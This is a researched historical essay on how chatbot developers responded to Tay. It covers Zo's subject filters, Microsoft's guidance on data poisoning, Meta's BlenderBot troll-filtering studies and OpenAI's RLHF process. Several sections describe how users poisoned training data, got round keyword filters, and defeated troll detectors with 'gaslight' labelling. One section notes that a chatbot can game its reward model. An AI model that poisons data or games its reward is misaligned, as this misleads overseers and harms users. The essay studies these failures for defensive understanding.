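Microsoft began testing Zo on the messaging app Kik in December 2016, a little over eight months after Tay's withdrawal. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot*, noted that Zo's most obvious precaution was avoiding politics. When somebody asked about Donald Trump, then president-elect, Zo replied, "People can say some awful things when talking politics so I don't discuss." A spokesperson told Vanian that Zo was part of research on "new conversation models" but did not explain why it was available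 only on Kik. Microsoft probably chose Kik partly because chats there, unlike tweets, are private.

The best evidence on Zo's training is a BuzzFeed News report from July 2017, more than a year after Tay, which said the bot had the same "technological backbone" as Tay. Microsoft told BuzzFeed that Zo's technology was "more evolved" and that its personality came from publicly available conversations and "some private chats", which the company used as training data.

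Microsoft did not say whether the private chats were conversations with Zo, with Tay or with neither, and it did not disclose how often it retrained the bot. Zo's weights may therefore have been frozen between releases, possibly because of Tay. But Microsoft never announced such a change, although it would have been natural to mention it in 2017 to a reporter who was asking whether Zo would repeat Tay's mistakes.

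Zo filtered messages by subject. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (2018) describes more than a year of conversations with it. Zo refused to engage with any message that mentioned Jews, Muslims, the Middle East or a well-known American politician, whatever else the message contained. When the reporter wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When the reporter added "for being Muslim", Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. If a user persisted, Zo ended the conversation with "like im better than u bye". Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation".

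Users could also get past the filters by accident. In its fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter, Zo called the Quran "very violent" in reply to a question about healthcare. The filter may have checked only the user's message for sensitive words, which would miss a sensitive subject that the bot raised itself. But Zo also gave an opinion on Osama bin Laden's capture when the reporter had typed only bin Laden's name, so the list of blocked subjects must have had gaps too.

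Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had acted to stop them. It said it objected to them because they would not encourage people to keep chatting, a standard close to the measure XiaoIce's developers used. The company also said that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, was "pretty happy" with its progress and would keep it running. The same month, Zo called Microsoft's own Windows operating system "spyware", and the company adjusted the bot again. Fortune reported in 2018 that staff constantly monitored Zo's conversations for changes in its behaviour.

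Zo lasted more than two and a half years, compared with Tay's 16 hours. Microsoft closed Zo in stages in 2019, ending its chats on Twitter, Skype and Kik in March, on Facebook in July and on GroupMe in September. This gradual closure looks like the retirement of an experimental product, unlike Tay's hasty withdrawal.

Zo is reasonable evidence that Microsoft changed its filters because of Tay. The company had prepared good answers on a few subjects when it launched Tay. With Zo, it extended this approach to whole areas of conversation, which made the bot considerably less tactful. Such a filter would have been equally useful on a bot that learned live and one that never learned.

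### Principles, committees and guidelines

At a company event in March 2016, within days of Tay's failure, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company wanted to build technology that "gets the best of humanity, not the worst" (Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*). The remark is evidence that Microsoft's leadership was concerned at the time, but it is too general to be evidence about training.

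About three months after Tay, Nadella published an essay in Slate. According to ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, he argued that people and AI could exist in harmony if developers worked under strict safeguards. The ITPro reporter interprets the essay as the origin of Microsoft's later policies and Tay as the "wake-up call" behind them. The article quotes Natasha Crampton, head of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, at some length, but none of the quotations links the policies to Tay.

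The next step was the Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee, which advised Microsoft but could not make or enforce policy. Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023) dates the committee to 2017 and the company's six AI principles, which the committee helped write, to 2018. Microsoft's *Responsible bots* (2018) dates their publication, in the book *The Future Computed*, to January 2018. The principles cover fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusion, transparency, and accountability. They are too broad to include a rule about live training, though such a rule could fit under several of them.

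Sources disagree about when Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI, which can enforce rules, a power Aether lacked. ITPro gives 2018, while Microsoft gives 2019, as does Crampton in Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*. The later date is more credible because it comes from the company and the person in charge of the office, and because ITPro itself says Crampton began running the office only in July 2019. Microsoft also introduced the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, a set of instructions for engineering teams, in 2019.

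Microsoft set up the enforcing body three years after Tay failed, long enough for other causes to have contributed. Neither of Microsoft's two histories of this work mentions Tay, and both begin in 2017. Companies seldom publicize their failures in such accounts, so the omission does not show that Tay was irrelevant, but it does mean that the evidence for a link comes from journalists and from executives' interviews.

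The Office's early work also covered more than chatbots. According to ITPro, the projects that the Office singled out for closer review in 2020 included anything for the public sector and systems that might infringe people's fundamental rights, deny them a service such as a loan, or harm them physically or psychologically. Tay might have qualified on grounds of harm. But the Office chose projects by their possible effects on people, so a chatbot would not have come up for review just because it learned from live user input.

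A ban on training on live user input is more likely to appear in rules written for chatbots. Microsoft (2018) published ten guidelines for developers of conversational AI on 14 November that year. Lili Cheng, whose lab had built Tay, announced them and credited lessons from work dating back to a 1995 graphical chat program and from "more recent work with tools such as Cortana and Zo" (Cortana was Microsoft's voice assistant). She did not list Tay, but the trade publication DevClass remarked that Tay had gone against many of the recommendations.

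The guidelines seem to have been written with Tay in mind. They advise developers to "limit the surface area for norms violations", so that a bot for ordering pizza does not discuss race or politics, and to use keyword filters and machine learning to detect offensive input. Cheng's announcement recommends classifiers for offensive text and tools for tracing the cause of an error. Building Tay under these rules would have required much more preparation.

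The guidelines are permissive, however, about learning from users. Microsoft's *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms*, a training course based on the guidelines, warns that "any system that can be exploited will be exploited". It says that when users report abuse, the feedback process "should allow your bot to learn from reports that are flagged as positives". It also recommends starting with broad filters on both sides of the conversation and adjusting them "as the bot and developers learn from users". Learning here could mean anything from staff editing a word list to retraining a classifier, but in any case Microsoft was telling other developers to let bots learn from the public under supervision.

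### Security guidance on poisoned data

Microsoft's security engineers came closest to addressing the problem that people usually associate with Tay. On 7 February 2019, Microsoft announced a paper, *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft*. The work must have been under way by January 2018, when *The Future Computed* referred to it. In its summary of the paper, Microsoft warns that attackers "don't need to compromise datasets when they are free to contribute to them", and that a system will eventually trust malicious examples if enough of them arrive in the right format. The summary does not name Tay, but a bot that trains on messages from strangers faces exactly this danger.

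In November 2019, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues published detailed instructions for engineers in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, telling them to "assume compromise/poisoning of the data you train from". They called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect or repair it and so many teams relied on unchecked public data.

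The document supplies questions for a security review. One is "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?", and a team that answers yes must explain how it validates and cleans them. Other questions cover whether the team would notice poisoned data, could trace a problem to when the data came in, and could return to an earlier version of the model. Another is about using "uncurated public content" for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes. The questions do not forbid either kind of training.

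A review of this kind can still discourage live learning by adding work. To answer the review's questions well, a team whose chatbot updates its weights after every message would have to check each message before the update, record which messages changed the weights, and keep earlier versions to restore. A team that retrains in batches can do the same checks between releases. Marshall and colleagues recommend, for example, measuring every day whether the training data has shifted, and rejecting examples that make the model worse. Both are much easier when the data is held before training. So the guidance probably pushed Microsoft's teams towards batch retraining, whether or not that was the aim.

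Some of the document's questions suggest that Tay prompted it. The questions cover what "trolling" would look like for a product, whether an attacker could cause a "PR backlash" by making the product do something, and how a team would handle "overtly biased data, such as from trolls". But the document's examples of poisoning are unlike Tay's case. In one, attackers submit antivirus software as malware so that a security product learns to block it. In another, hackers alter a website from which a company collects prices for oil futures. A companion guide to ranking security flaws, also by Marshall and colleagues, repeats these examples and does not name Tay.

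Other material does make the connection. A post on machine learning security in a Microsoft forum for cloud customers calls the attack on Tay "an early example of data poisoning" and states that the model learned from Twitter interactions. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that Microsoft drew on Tay for a catalogue of attacks that it published with the research organisation MITRE in 2020. Microsoft's announcement of the catalogue, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), does not mention Tay, however.

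Together, the security documents are the best evidence that Tay made Microsoft more cautious about training on users' input. They show only that by 2019 its engineers had to treat such input as hostile and be ready to defend their use of it, and that at least some people at the company associated this danger with Tay.

### What the executives remember

Four senior people at Microsoft have described Tay's effect on the company in interviews or at public events. Nadella did so in 2017 at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, where he said the episode had "really influenced our design principles" (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). He said designers must accept responsibility for how an AI behaves, foresee attacks, test the system, and make sure that it "does not lose control". His account is retrospective, but he gave it only about 18 months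 after the event, and he was the person best placed to know why the principles exist.

Eric Horvitz, the research director who had ordered the internal inquiry, told Fortune in 2018 that he could now "love the example" of Tay. He said Microsoft now rolled out its social chatbots slowly and watched them closely as the number of users grew. Zo's launch on a single messaging app fits his description.

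Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, discussed Tay on the podcast *Hard Fork* in February 2023. According to Mollman's report, he said the lesson had not been "we should never do this again" but that Microsoft had "to really get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics". He called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for that work. "This" could mean releasing a chatbot to the public, letting it learn from them, or both. If Scott meant to include learning, he was denying that Microsoft had ruled it out.

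Sarah Bird, who led the engineering side of Microsoft's responsible AI work, said in August 2023 that Tay was "a very important learning experience in the company". CTech's *Bird’s eye view* adds, in the reporter's words rather than Bird's, that Microsoft established her department as a result. Bird worked at Facebook for a year and a half between 2017 and 2019, so she may have missed some of the decisions about Aether and the principles.

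All four remember Tay as important, and their accounts agree with one another and with Microsoft's behaviour. The accounts still call for some caution, because Nadella was promoting a book and Scott's interview came out three days after Microsoft had presented a new chatbot to the press. A failure also makes a better story if the company learned responsibility from it. Scott's "one of" allows for other causes as well.

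None of the four credits Tay with a rule against live training. The published interviews do not show anyone asking them about it, so their silence is weaker evidence than a denial. It is still informative, because a promise that the new bot could not learn from trolls would have been the most reassuring thing Scott could say about a product that reporters were already comparing with Tay. He talked instead about principles and preparing the company to apply them.

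### Bing Chat

Scott was discussing a new version of the search engine Bing, with a chatbot that ran on a model from OpenAI. Microsoft had prepared for it far more thoroughly than for Tay. In the summer of 2022, according to Crampton in Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, testers probed the raw model for weaknesses. By November the company had worked out how to measure some of them, including the model's tendency to invent facts. It then gave a small group of users access, to learn from them before the wider release.

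Bing Chat soon misbehaved anyway, mostly in long conversations. According to CTech, a character called Sydney appeared in conversations of 15 or more questions and began to declare its love for users. It tried to persuade Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, to leave his wife. Bing Chat sent other users swearing and hate speech.

The cause was probably the context. As a conversation grows, Microsoft's instructions make up less of what the model reads and the strange exchanges make up more, which can change the bot's manner completely. Microsoft's first remedy, limiting the number of turns in a conversation, fits this explanation because it would have done nothing for a bot whose weights had been changed by the abuse.

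Microsoft also changed the *system prompt*, the instructions an operator puts into the context before the user's input. Bird told CTech that each day staff reviewed examples people had shared, looked for a pattern in the failures, and adjusted the system, for instance by updating this prompt. A new prompt affects every user's next conversation, and engineers can restore the old one at once if the change makes matters worse.

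Bing Chat was therefore changing daily in response to its users, nearly as fast as people had imagined Tay changing. But Microsoft's staff read the conversations and decided what to change, much as Wallace's botmaster had done for A.L.I.C.E. To help them, Bird's team turned Microsoft's 20-page guide, which expert linguists used to classify hate speech, into instructions with which the GPT-4 model could score conversations without a human reader.

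Fixed weights did not stop new text from the public getting into Bing's replies. In April 2023 the American law professor Jonathan Turley learned that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him, and protested in a USA Today column. When a Washington Post reporter asked ChatGPT and Bing about it, ChatGPT refused to answer, but Bing repeated the accusation and cited Turley's own column among its sources. Bing based its answers on web search results, so it had most likely found the column and misread it, which required no training.

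Microsoft was much less clear about whether anyone would later train on the conversations. Bird gave the system prompt as her example of an adjustment, and Crampton spoke of "new mitigations" and of what the company had learned from early users. Neither mentioned training on the chats or ruled it out. Two years later, King, Klyman and colleagues found that Microsoft was one of six companies feeding users' inputs back into their models.

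## Meta's BlenderBot: learning from the public in batches

Microsoft said little about how it trained on users' conversations, but researchers at Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, published their methods, their failures and much of their data. Between 2019 and 2023 they built a series of chatbots designed to improve by talking to people. Jason Weston, of the company's AI research laboratory, co-wrote all five main papers. The papers show what researchers at one large company thought about learning from the public in the years after Tay, and they report measurements of how much damage hostile users can do.

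### The self-feeding chatbot

Less than three years after Tay's withdrawal, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) argued in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* that developers were wasting most of their potential training data. A chatbot holds most of its conversations after it has been trained, and those conversations are plentiful, cheap and close to what users want to talk about. The team's "self-feeding chatbot" collected new training examples from these conversations.

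A bot that trains on everything in its own conversations gets worse because it learns to repeat its mistakes. The team therefore had it imitate only what people typed, and only when a conversation seemed to be going well. A separate network read the user's latest message and estimated the user's satisfaction from 0 to 1. A message such as "What are you talking about?" would lower the estimate. If the estimate was above 0.5, the program saved the message as an example of a good reply to what came before. If it was below 0.5, the bot said, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the answer.

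The bot could have used only about half of the answers word for word. Others were instructions, such as "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is". The team didn't clean them up and trained the model to predict the feedback it would get, which also improved its ordinary conversation.

The users in the experiment were crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. They supplied 60,000 messages that the bot imitated and 60,000 answers to its question. To test a model, the researchers gave it a conversation and 20 possible replies, and counted how often it picked the one a human had written. A model trained on 20,000 examples from conversations between humans got 30.3 per cent right, and adding the new data raised this to 39.7 per cent. A model that started with about 131,000 human examples improved only from 44.7 to 46.3 per cent. Learning from users therefore helped most when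 a developer had little other data.

Hancock and colleagues did not filter what the crowdworkers wrote, although they found some poor answers when they checked later. They wanted a process that needed no intervention by developers, unlike Wallace's arrangement for A.L.I.C.E., in which a human editor approved each new reply. Paid workers have little reason to sabotage a bot, so the experiment could not show whether learning from unfiltered replies would be safe with the public. The paper cites nothing on Tay.

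The team retrained the model periodically, in batches. Retraining halfway through the collection of feedback made the model 0.4 percentage points more accurate than collecting all the feedback at once, because the later feedback addressed mistakes the current model was still making. The researchers suggested that retraining more often, or updating the model "in an online manner", might increase the gain, but they left this to future work. In January 2019, then, Facebook's researchers still regarded online learning as a promising way to make training more efficient, and they raised no safety objection when they proposed it.

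### LIGHT

The next experiment, described in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020), involved the public. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues criticise the usual practice of training a model on a fixed dataset and then freezing it. They attribute this practice to the cost of experiments with paid workers, whose interests also differ from those of real users. They add that companies keep their commercial chatbots closed to outside researchers, partly for privacy reasons, but they do not mention a fear of trolls.

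Their solution was LIGHT, a free online game set in a fantasy world. Each player acted as one character and talked with another run by the model, and each character spoke six times. A second model awarded stars for good acting. By the time the team stopped collecting data for the paper, 13,188 people had played and the game had produced more than 41,000 conversations. The team paid only for advertising, which cost a fifth as much per message as crowdsourced data.

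The researchers trained a first version on conversations between crowdworkers and put it in the game. They added about 51,000 examples from players, retrained the model and released the new version, then did the same with a further 180,000. On the same kind of test with 20 candidate replies, using conversations from the game, accuracy rose from 81.6 per cent in the first round to 84.6 and then 87.6 per cent. Adding the game data also made players slightly more likely to go on to another conversation, by 1.3 percentage points with a margin of error of 0.7 points.

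To guard against offensive language, the team used a classifier to check messages from both sides and limited the bot to a list of replies vetted in advance. Players therefore could not make it repeat an insult, as Tay's users had done. The game also made some threatening lines harmless, such as "I'm going to steal your money" from a character who is a thief. Players used the word "stab" 8.5 times as often as the crowdworkers had, and "hug" 3.7 times as often.

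When the team filtered out the conversations with the lowest acting scores, accuracy fell slightly, from 87.1 to 86.7 per cent, so even careless players' conversations were useful for training. But LIGHT had attracted people who wanted to play a part, and a chatbot on an open website was likely to attract worse-behaved users.

### BlenderBot 3 and its footnote

On 5 August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot with 175 billion weights, to adults in the United States. The full title of its technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), describes an agent that "continually" learns, and marks the word with an asterisk. According to the footnote, the bot will keep learning over time from its conversations, but training will take place in "successive large batches" and "the model is not updated online".

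New text could still affect the bot's replies through its context, which included internet search results and a memory of what each user had told it. If a user wrote, "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!", the program might store the note "I have a black cat." Users' words had also reached the weights, though more slowly, because the training data included conversations from LIGHT's players two years earlier.

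Users could mark each reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, say why they disliked it, and sometimes explain what the bot should have done better. They could also untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. A safety classifier and a list of keywords checked the user's messages and the bot's replies, and if either seemed unsafe, the bot changed the subject.

In their survey of earlier research, Shuster and colleagues warn that members of the public may not care enough to give useful feedback and that some may be adversarial, "as in the case of Microsoft's Tay". They then call for learning methods that can withstand such people, which is contemporary evidence that Tay influenced the project. A bot that learns in batches needs these methods as much as one that learns live.

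The paper does not give Tay as the reason for using batches. The footnote gives no reason, and the closest thing to one is in the discussion of limitations, where the paper warns that people may try to teach the model misinformation or toxic behaviour and that the team's filters will miss some of it. A model trained on the new data "must therefore not be deployed until" researchers have studied how the training affects its safety. This rules out online learning, which leaves no time for such a study. The passage does not mention Tay, though its writers could easily have had it in mind if they knew the story.

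The research plan would have required training in batches even without Tay. The team intended to publish the conversations, release successive versions of the model and compare each version with the one before, which requires fixed weights. The group had also been retraining in batches since the self-feeding chatbot, whose paid users posed little threat. Tay may have given the researchers another reason to continue, but they would probably have done much the same without it, except perhaps worry less about filters.

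### Helpers and trolls

A companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), tested such filters. It cites an earlier article about Tay, which it gives as an example of people deliberately teaching a chatbot to behave badly. Its experiments use a benchmark called SafetyMix, in which a model learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels supplied by users, some of whom lie.

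Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten from each simulated user. The messages came from earlier crowdsourced data with known correct labels, so the researchers could add false labels and measure their effect. They mixed "helpers", who always labelled correctly, with an equal number of trolls of one type at a time, then measured the trained model's error rate on clean data. They gave safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so guessing would produce a 50 per cent error rate. The filter in the last column, the most successful overall, removes both suspicious users and suspicious messages.

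| Users in the training data | What the trolls do | Error with standard training | Error with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | No trolls | 4% | 5% |
| Helpers and ordinary trolls | Reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 12% |
| Helpers and "master trolls" | Reverse 80% of labels on messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 11% |
| Helpers and "lazy trolls" | Label 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% |
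| Helpers and "safe trolls" | Mark everything safe | 21% | 10% |
| Helpers and "unsafe trolls" | Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 10% |
| Helpers and "gaslight trolls" | Send only unsafe messages that are hard to judge, and mark them safe | 21% | 28% |

The 31 per cent error matters for the argument about Tay because it came from ordinary batch training. Collecting the data first gives a company time to remove the trolls' contributions, but it protects the model only if the company does so before training.

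The filters cross-checked the users' labels against a model's. The program split the training messages into several parts, trained a model on all but one, and compared the model's labels for the remaining part with the users' labels. It repeated this for each part. The simplest filter removed every message on which the model and the user disagreed, which cut the error with ordinary trolls from 31 to 19 per cent. The filter in the table first removed everything from users who disagreed with the model too often, then removed the remaining disputed messages. This cut the error to 12 per cent, fairly close to the 8 per cent that the researchers achieved by using the correct answers to remove all the false labels.

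Another method blended trust in a message with trust in its author. Let *p* be the model's estimate of the probability that the message is unsafe. Trust in the message is *p* if the user marked it unsafe, and 1 − *p* if the user marked it safe. The score is then:

score = α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the author's other messages

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message itself counts. Suppose a user marks a message safe and the model puts the probability that it is unsafe at 0.4, so that trust in the message is 0.6. The user's three other messages have trust values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.2. With α at 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the same message had come from somebody whose other messages averaged 0.9, it would have scored 0.75. A filter that removes anything below 0.5 would drop the first and keep the second, although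 the text and the label are identical. With α at 1 the author's record would not count, and the filter would keep both. (The paper says this happens when α is 0, which does not fit its own formula.)

The blended score reduced the error with ordinary trolls to 15 per cent. It works because trolls tend to be repeat offenders, so a doubtful message is more likely to be malicious if its author has sent others like it.

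Gaslight trolls defeat this reasoning. They send, for example, insults without any swear words and mark them safe. Nobody in the training data labels such insults correctly, so the cross-checking model may give one only a 0.2 probability of being unsafe, which makes its trust score 0.8. The troll's other messages score much the same, and the filter keeps them all. It may also remove honest users' labels that disagree with the badly trained model's predictions. When the researchers filtered message by message in this setting, only 29 per cent of the messages they removed came from trolls. Every filter that removed data did worse than no filter at all, and the one that removed whole users had the highest error, at 38 per cent.

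Ju and colleagues also examined real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31 per cent of the human messages to be poor, and 42 per cent of those, or about 13 per cent of all human messages, to be rude or inappropriate. The researchers tried to pick out the poor messages in a sample of 527. Taking the same user's other messages into account again worked better than judging each message alone. The users had not labelled their own messages, so the program had to treat them all as marked safe, much like those of gaslight trolls. The method still did better than it had against the simulated gaslight trolls, probably because this time the team used a safety classifier already trained on other data, which trolls in these conversations could not corrupt.

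Cross-checking also gives a practical reason to prefer batches, because the program needs a collection of messages to divide into parts and several messages from the same person to judge that person's record. An online learner that updates after a stranger's first message has neither. So if Tay persuaded the researchers to take trolls seriously, it may have indirectly led them to use batches, though they never said so.

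### The launch and the comparisons with Tay

BlenderBot 3 caused a smaller version of the Tay scandal. Three days after the launch, Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, reported that the bot had repeated Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. The website Input reported that the bot told a Wall Street Journal reporter that Donald Trump "will always be" president, and reminded its readers of Tay. TechRadar's *Meta is asking the public for help with its chatbot* also used Tay as a warning, and Uproxx titled its article *Did Meta learn nothing from the failed Tay experiment?*

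The comparison to Tay is fair in that Meta had also given the public access to a bot that could say terrible things, but the public had not trained BlenderBot to say them. Meta had not retrained the model since the launch, so the weekend's visitors could not have changed its weights. The offensive replies must have come from what the model had learned before the launch, from web pages it found, or from the conversation and the bot's stored memories.

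Meta's publicity made the misunderstanding easy. The launch post, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), reported early signs that wider use was making the bot better and safer, a claim very similar to Microsoft's advertising for Tay. The post did describe a cycle of collecting feedback, improving the model and releasing it again, but the plain statement that the model did not learn online was in a footnote to a technical paper.

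Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, responded on 8 August. She called the offensive replies "painful to see" but argued that public demonstrations "are important for building truly robust conversational AI systems". Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations and would use them to improve the bot. She pointed out that users had to be over 18, acknowledge that the bot might make offensive statements, and agree not to provoke it into making them.

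Pineau reported that users had flagged only 0.11 per cent of 260,000 replies as inappropriate, or just under 300. That figure counts only complaints, and most people do not bother to complain. When Meta later paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the bot's messages, they found 1.1 per cent inappropriate, about ten times the rate users had flagged.

Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, but Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online and kept collecting conversations for months. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, remarked on the difference, writing that "now, such things are seen as necessary for the A.I.'s training". Meyer thought this reasonable, and suspected that limiting the bot to the United States had spared Meta trouble in countries such as Germany, which takes a much stricter view of Holocaust denial. BlenderBot 3 was easier to defend than a product because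 it was a research project and Meta had warned its users in advance. But Meta's researchers still planned to train on what the public typed, even though they had cited Tay, expected hostile users and attracted plenty of them, and the press had compared them with Microsoft.

### BlenderBot 3x

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes BlenderBot 3x, a version trained with data from the chatbot's public website. Xu and colleagues also released more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback from users who had agreed to share their data.

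About 30 per cent of users had adversarial conversations, defined in the paper as those in which the safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of the messages. Crowdworkers rated only 45 per cent of the human messages in these conversations as good, against 75 per cent in ordinary ones. Even in adversarial conversations, 77 per cent of the bot's messages were good, and 2.4 per cent were inappropriate, compared with 23 per cent of the humans' messages.

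The researchers first compared training methods on a smaller model with 3 billion weights, using a reward model, a program trained to predict whether a person would call a reply good. When they added everything users had typed to the training data, the share of good replies by this measure fell from about 83 to 79 per cent. This test directly measured what many people believed had happened to Tay, and the harm was modest. The same approach had improved the bot in LIGHT, so the result depends heavily on who the users are and what they came to do.

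Users' ratings were more useful than their conversation. A reward model trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public agreed with paid judges 80.7 per cent of the time, and removing unreliable users raised this to 82 per cent. A reward model trained on about 23,000 ratings from crowdworkers reached 88.8 per cent. This comparison favours the crowdworkers, because similar workers supplied the correct answers for the test. Still, a company that could afford paid ratings had good reason to prefer them.

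Xu and colleagues then used the reward model to sort the bot's own past replies into good and bad. They trained the new model to imitate the good ones. For each bad one, they lowered the probability of its words and raised that of other words the model was also likely to produce, a method called the Cringe loss. Two rounds of this raised the small model's share of good replies to 94.5 per cent, as judged by the reward model.

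After this training, the small model's share of safe replies in the most adversarial conversations fell from 64 to 60 per cent. The team then taught it to answer unsafe messages with a stock line suggesting another subject. This made almost all its replies safe, but the model also began using the line in harmless conversations, the same fault that had made Zo tactless, and its share of good replies fell from 90 to 40 per cent. The team largely solved the problem by varying the wording and adding training examples that discouraged the line in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies in the most adversarial conversations then reached 99.6 per cent, with no loss of quality as measured by the reward model.

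For the full-sized model, the researchers threw out apparently good examples from any user who had also produced unsafe ones, following the earlier study of trolls. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers rated 94.4 per cent of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, up from 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3. The crowdworkers rated only conversations that the team had judged safe, so the comparison does not measure how the bot handles trolls. On the public website, the share of replies that users marked with a thumbs up rose from 2.1 to 3.5 per cent, and the share with a thumbs down fell from 1.6 to 1.4 per cent.

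Publicity seems to have attracted many of the trolls. Before the launch, the team had used advertisements to bring a small number of people to the website, and those users were much less hostile. After the news reports and social media posts, far more users wanted to argue about politics, Facebook and its chief executive.

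## OpenAI and Anthropic: paid raters, user ratings and scheduled updates

Meta's researchers let adults across the United States talk to their chatbot and then had to work out whose contributions to trust. OpenAI and Anthropic largely avoided that problem in the research that led to ChatGPT and Claude, because they paid small groups of people to judge the models' answers. Neither company had a learning chatbot to switch off after Tay, so Tay could have influenced them only through what they chose to build. OpenAI was three months old in March 2016, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic five years later.

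Both built on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people, or a model of their judgments, score highly. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games, not as a defence against trolls, and later used it to train models that summarise text.

### From a customer's prompt to new weights

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest public description of OpenAI's process. The language model GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on a web page, which is different from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained a version of it, InstructGPT, to follow instructions. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

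The process starts with prompts, the requests that people type. Most came from customers trying out an early InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. OpenAI left out data from customers who had built the model into their own products. Ouyang and colleagues explain that "it was easier to get informed consent" in the Playground, where a notice told users that OpenAI might train on their prompts. They removed personal information and near duplicates, and took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer to keep the uses varied. That limit would also stop a single troll from dominating the data, but they don't give this as a reason.

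OpenAI then hired about 40 contractors to judge the answers, recruiting them through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own labels and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they could judge, and made the final choice subjectively. The chosen contractors still agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time.

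The contractors' work went into three rounds of training, which used different mixtures of prompts:

| Round | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example of a good answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 31,144 | Nothing |

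In the first round, GPT-3 learned to imitate the contractors' answers. In the second, OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings. A reward model gives every answer a score, and the difference between two scores implies a probability:

probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose the model scores a rude answer at 0.5 and a polite one at −0.5, and the rater prefers the polite one. The model gave that choice a probability of 27 per cent, so the loss is 1.31. Training raises the polite answer's score and lowers the rude one's. If the two scores are eventually swapped, the probability rises to 73 per cent and the loss falls to 0.31. A single ranking of nine answers provides 36 such pairs.

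In the last round, the chatbot answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training program changed the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human judged these answers. A reward model is only an imperfect copy of its raters' taste, however, and a chatbot that trains against it for long enough can find answers that score well without being good. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that had imitated the contractors:

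total reward = reward model's score − 0.02 × log(probability of the answer now / probability before this round)

An answer that has become 100 times as probable loses about 0.09 points, so the chatbot can change a lot if the reward model gives the new answers much higher scores.

OpenAI could release the result after testing it on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time when comparing them with the original GPT-3's. The last round needed less than 2 per cent of the computing used for GPT-3, so it is practical for a company to repeat. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can keep repeating the second and third rounds with fresh comparisons.

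Contractors therefore decided what counted as a good answer to the customer prompts the model practised on. A customer's abusive sentence might become a prompt, but the model would not learn to imitate it unless a contractor wrote or preferred a similarly abusive answer. This was a much stronger safeguard than Cleverbot had, because Cleverbot could reuse a stranger's line as a reply.

The barrier had a large gap, though, because OpenAI told the contractors during training to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. If a customer asked for something offensive, the most helpful answer could well be an offensive one. When asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but when asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues left refusals to later work. A team whose main worry was another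 Tay would probably have started with refusals, because Tay failed by following the instruction "repeat after me".

### Anthropic's weekly models

Anthropic ran the cycle faster. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model. At each turn, they picked the more helpful and honest of two possible replies.

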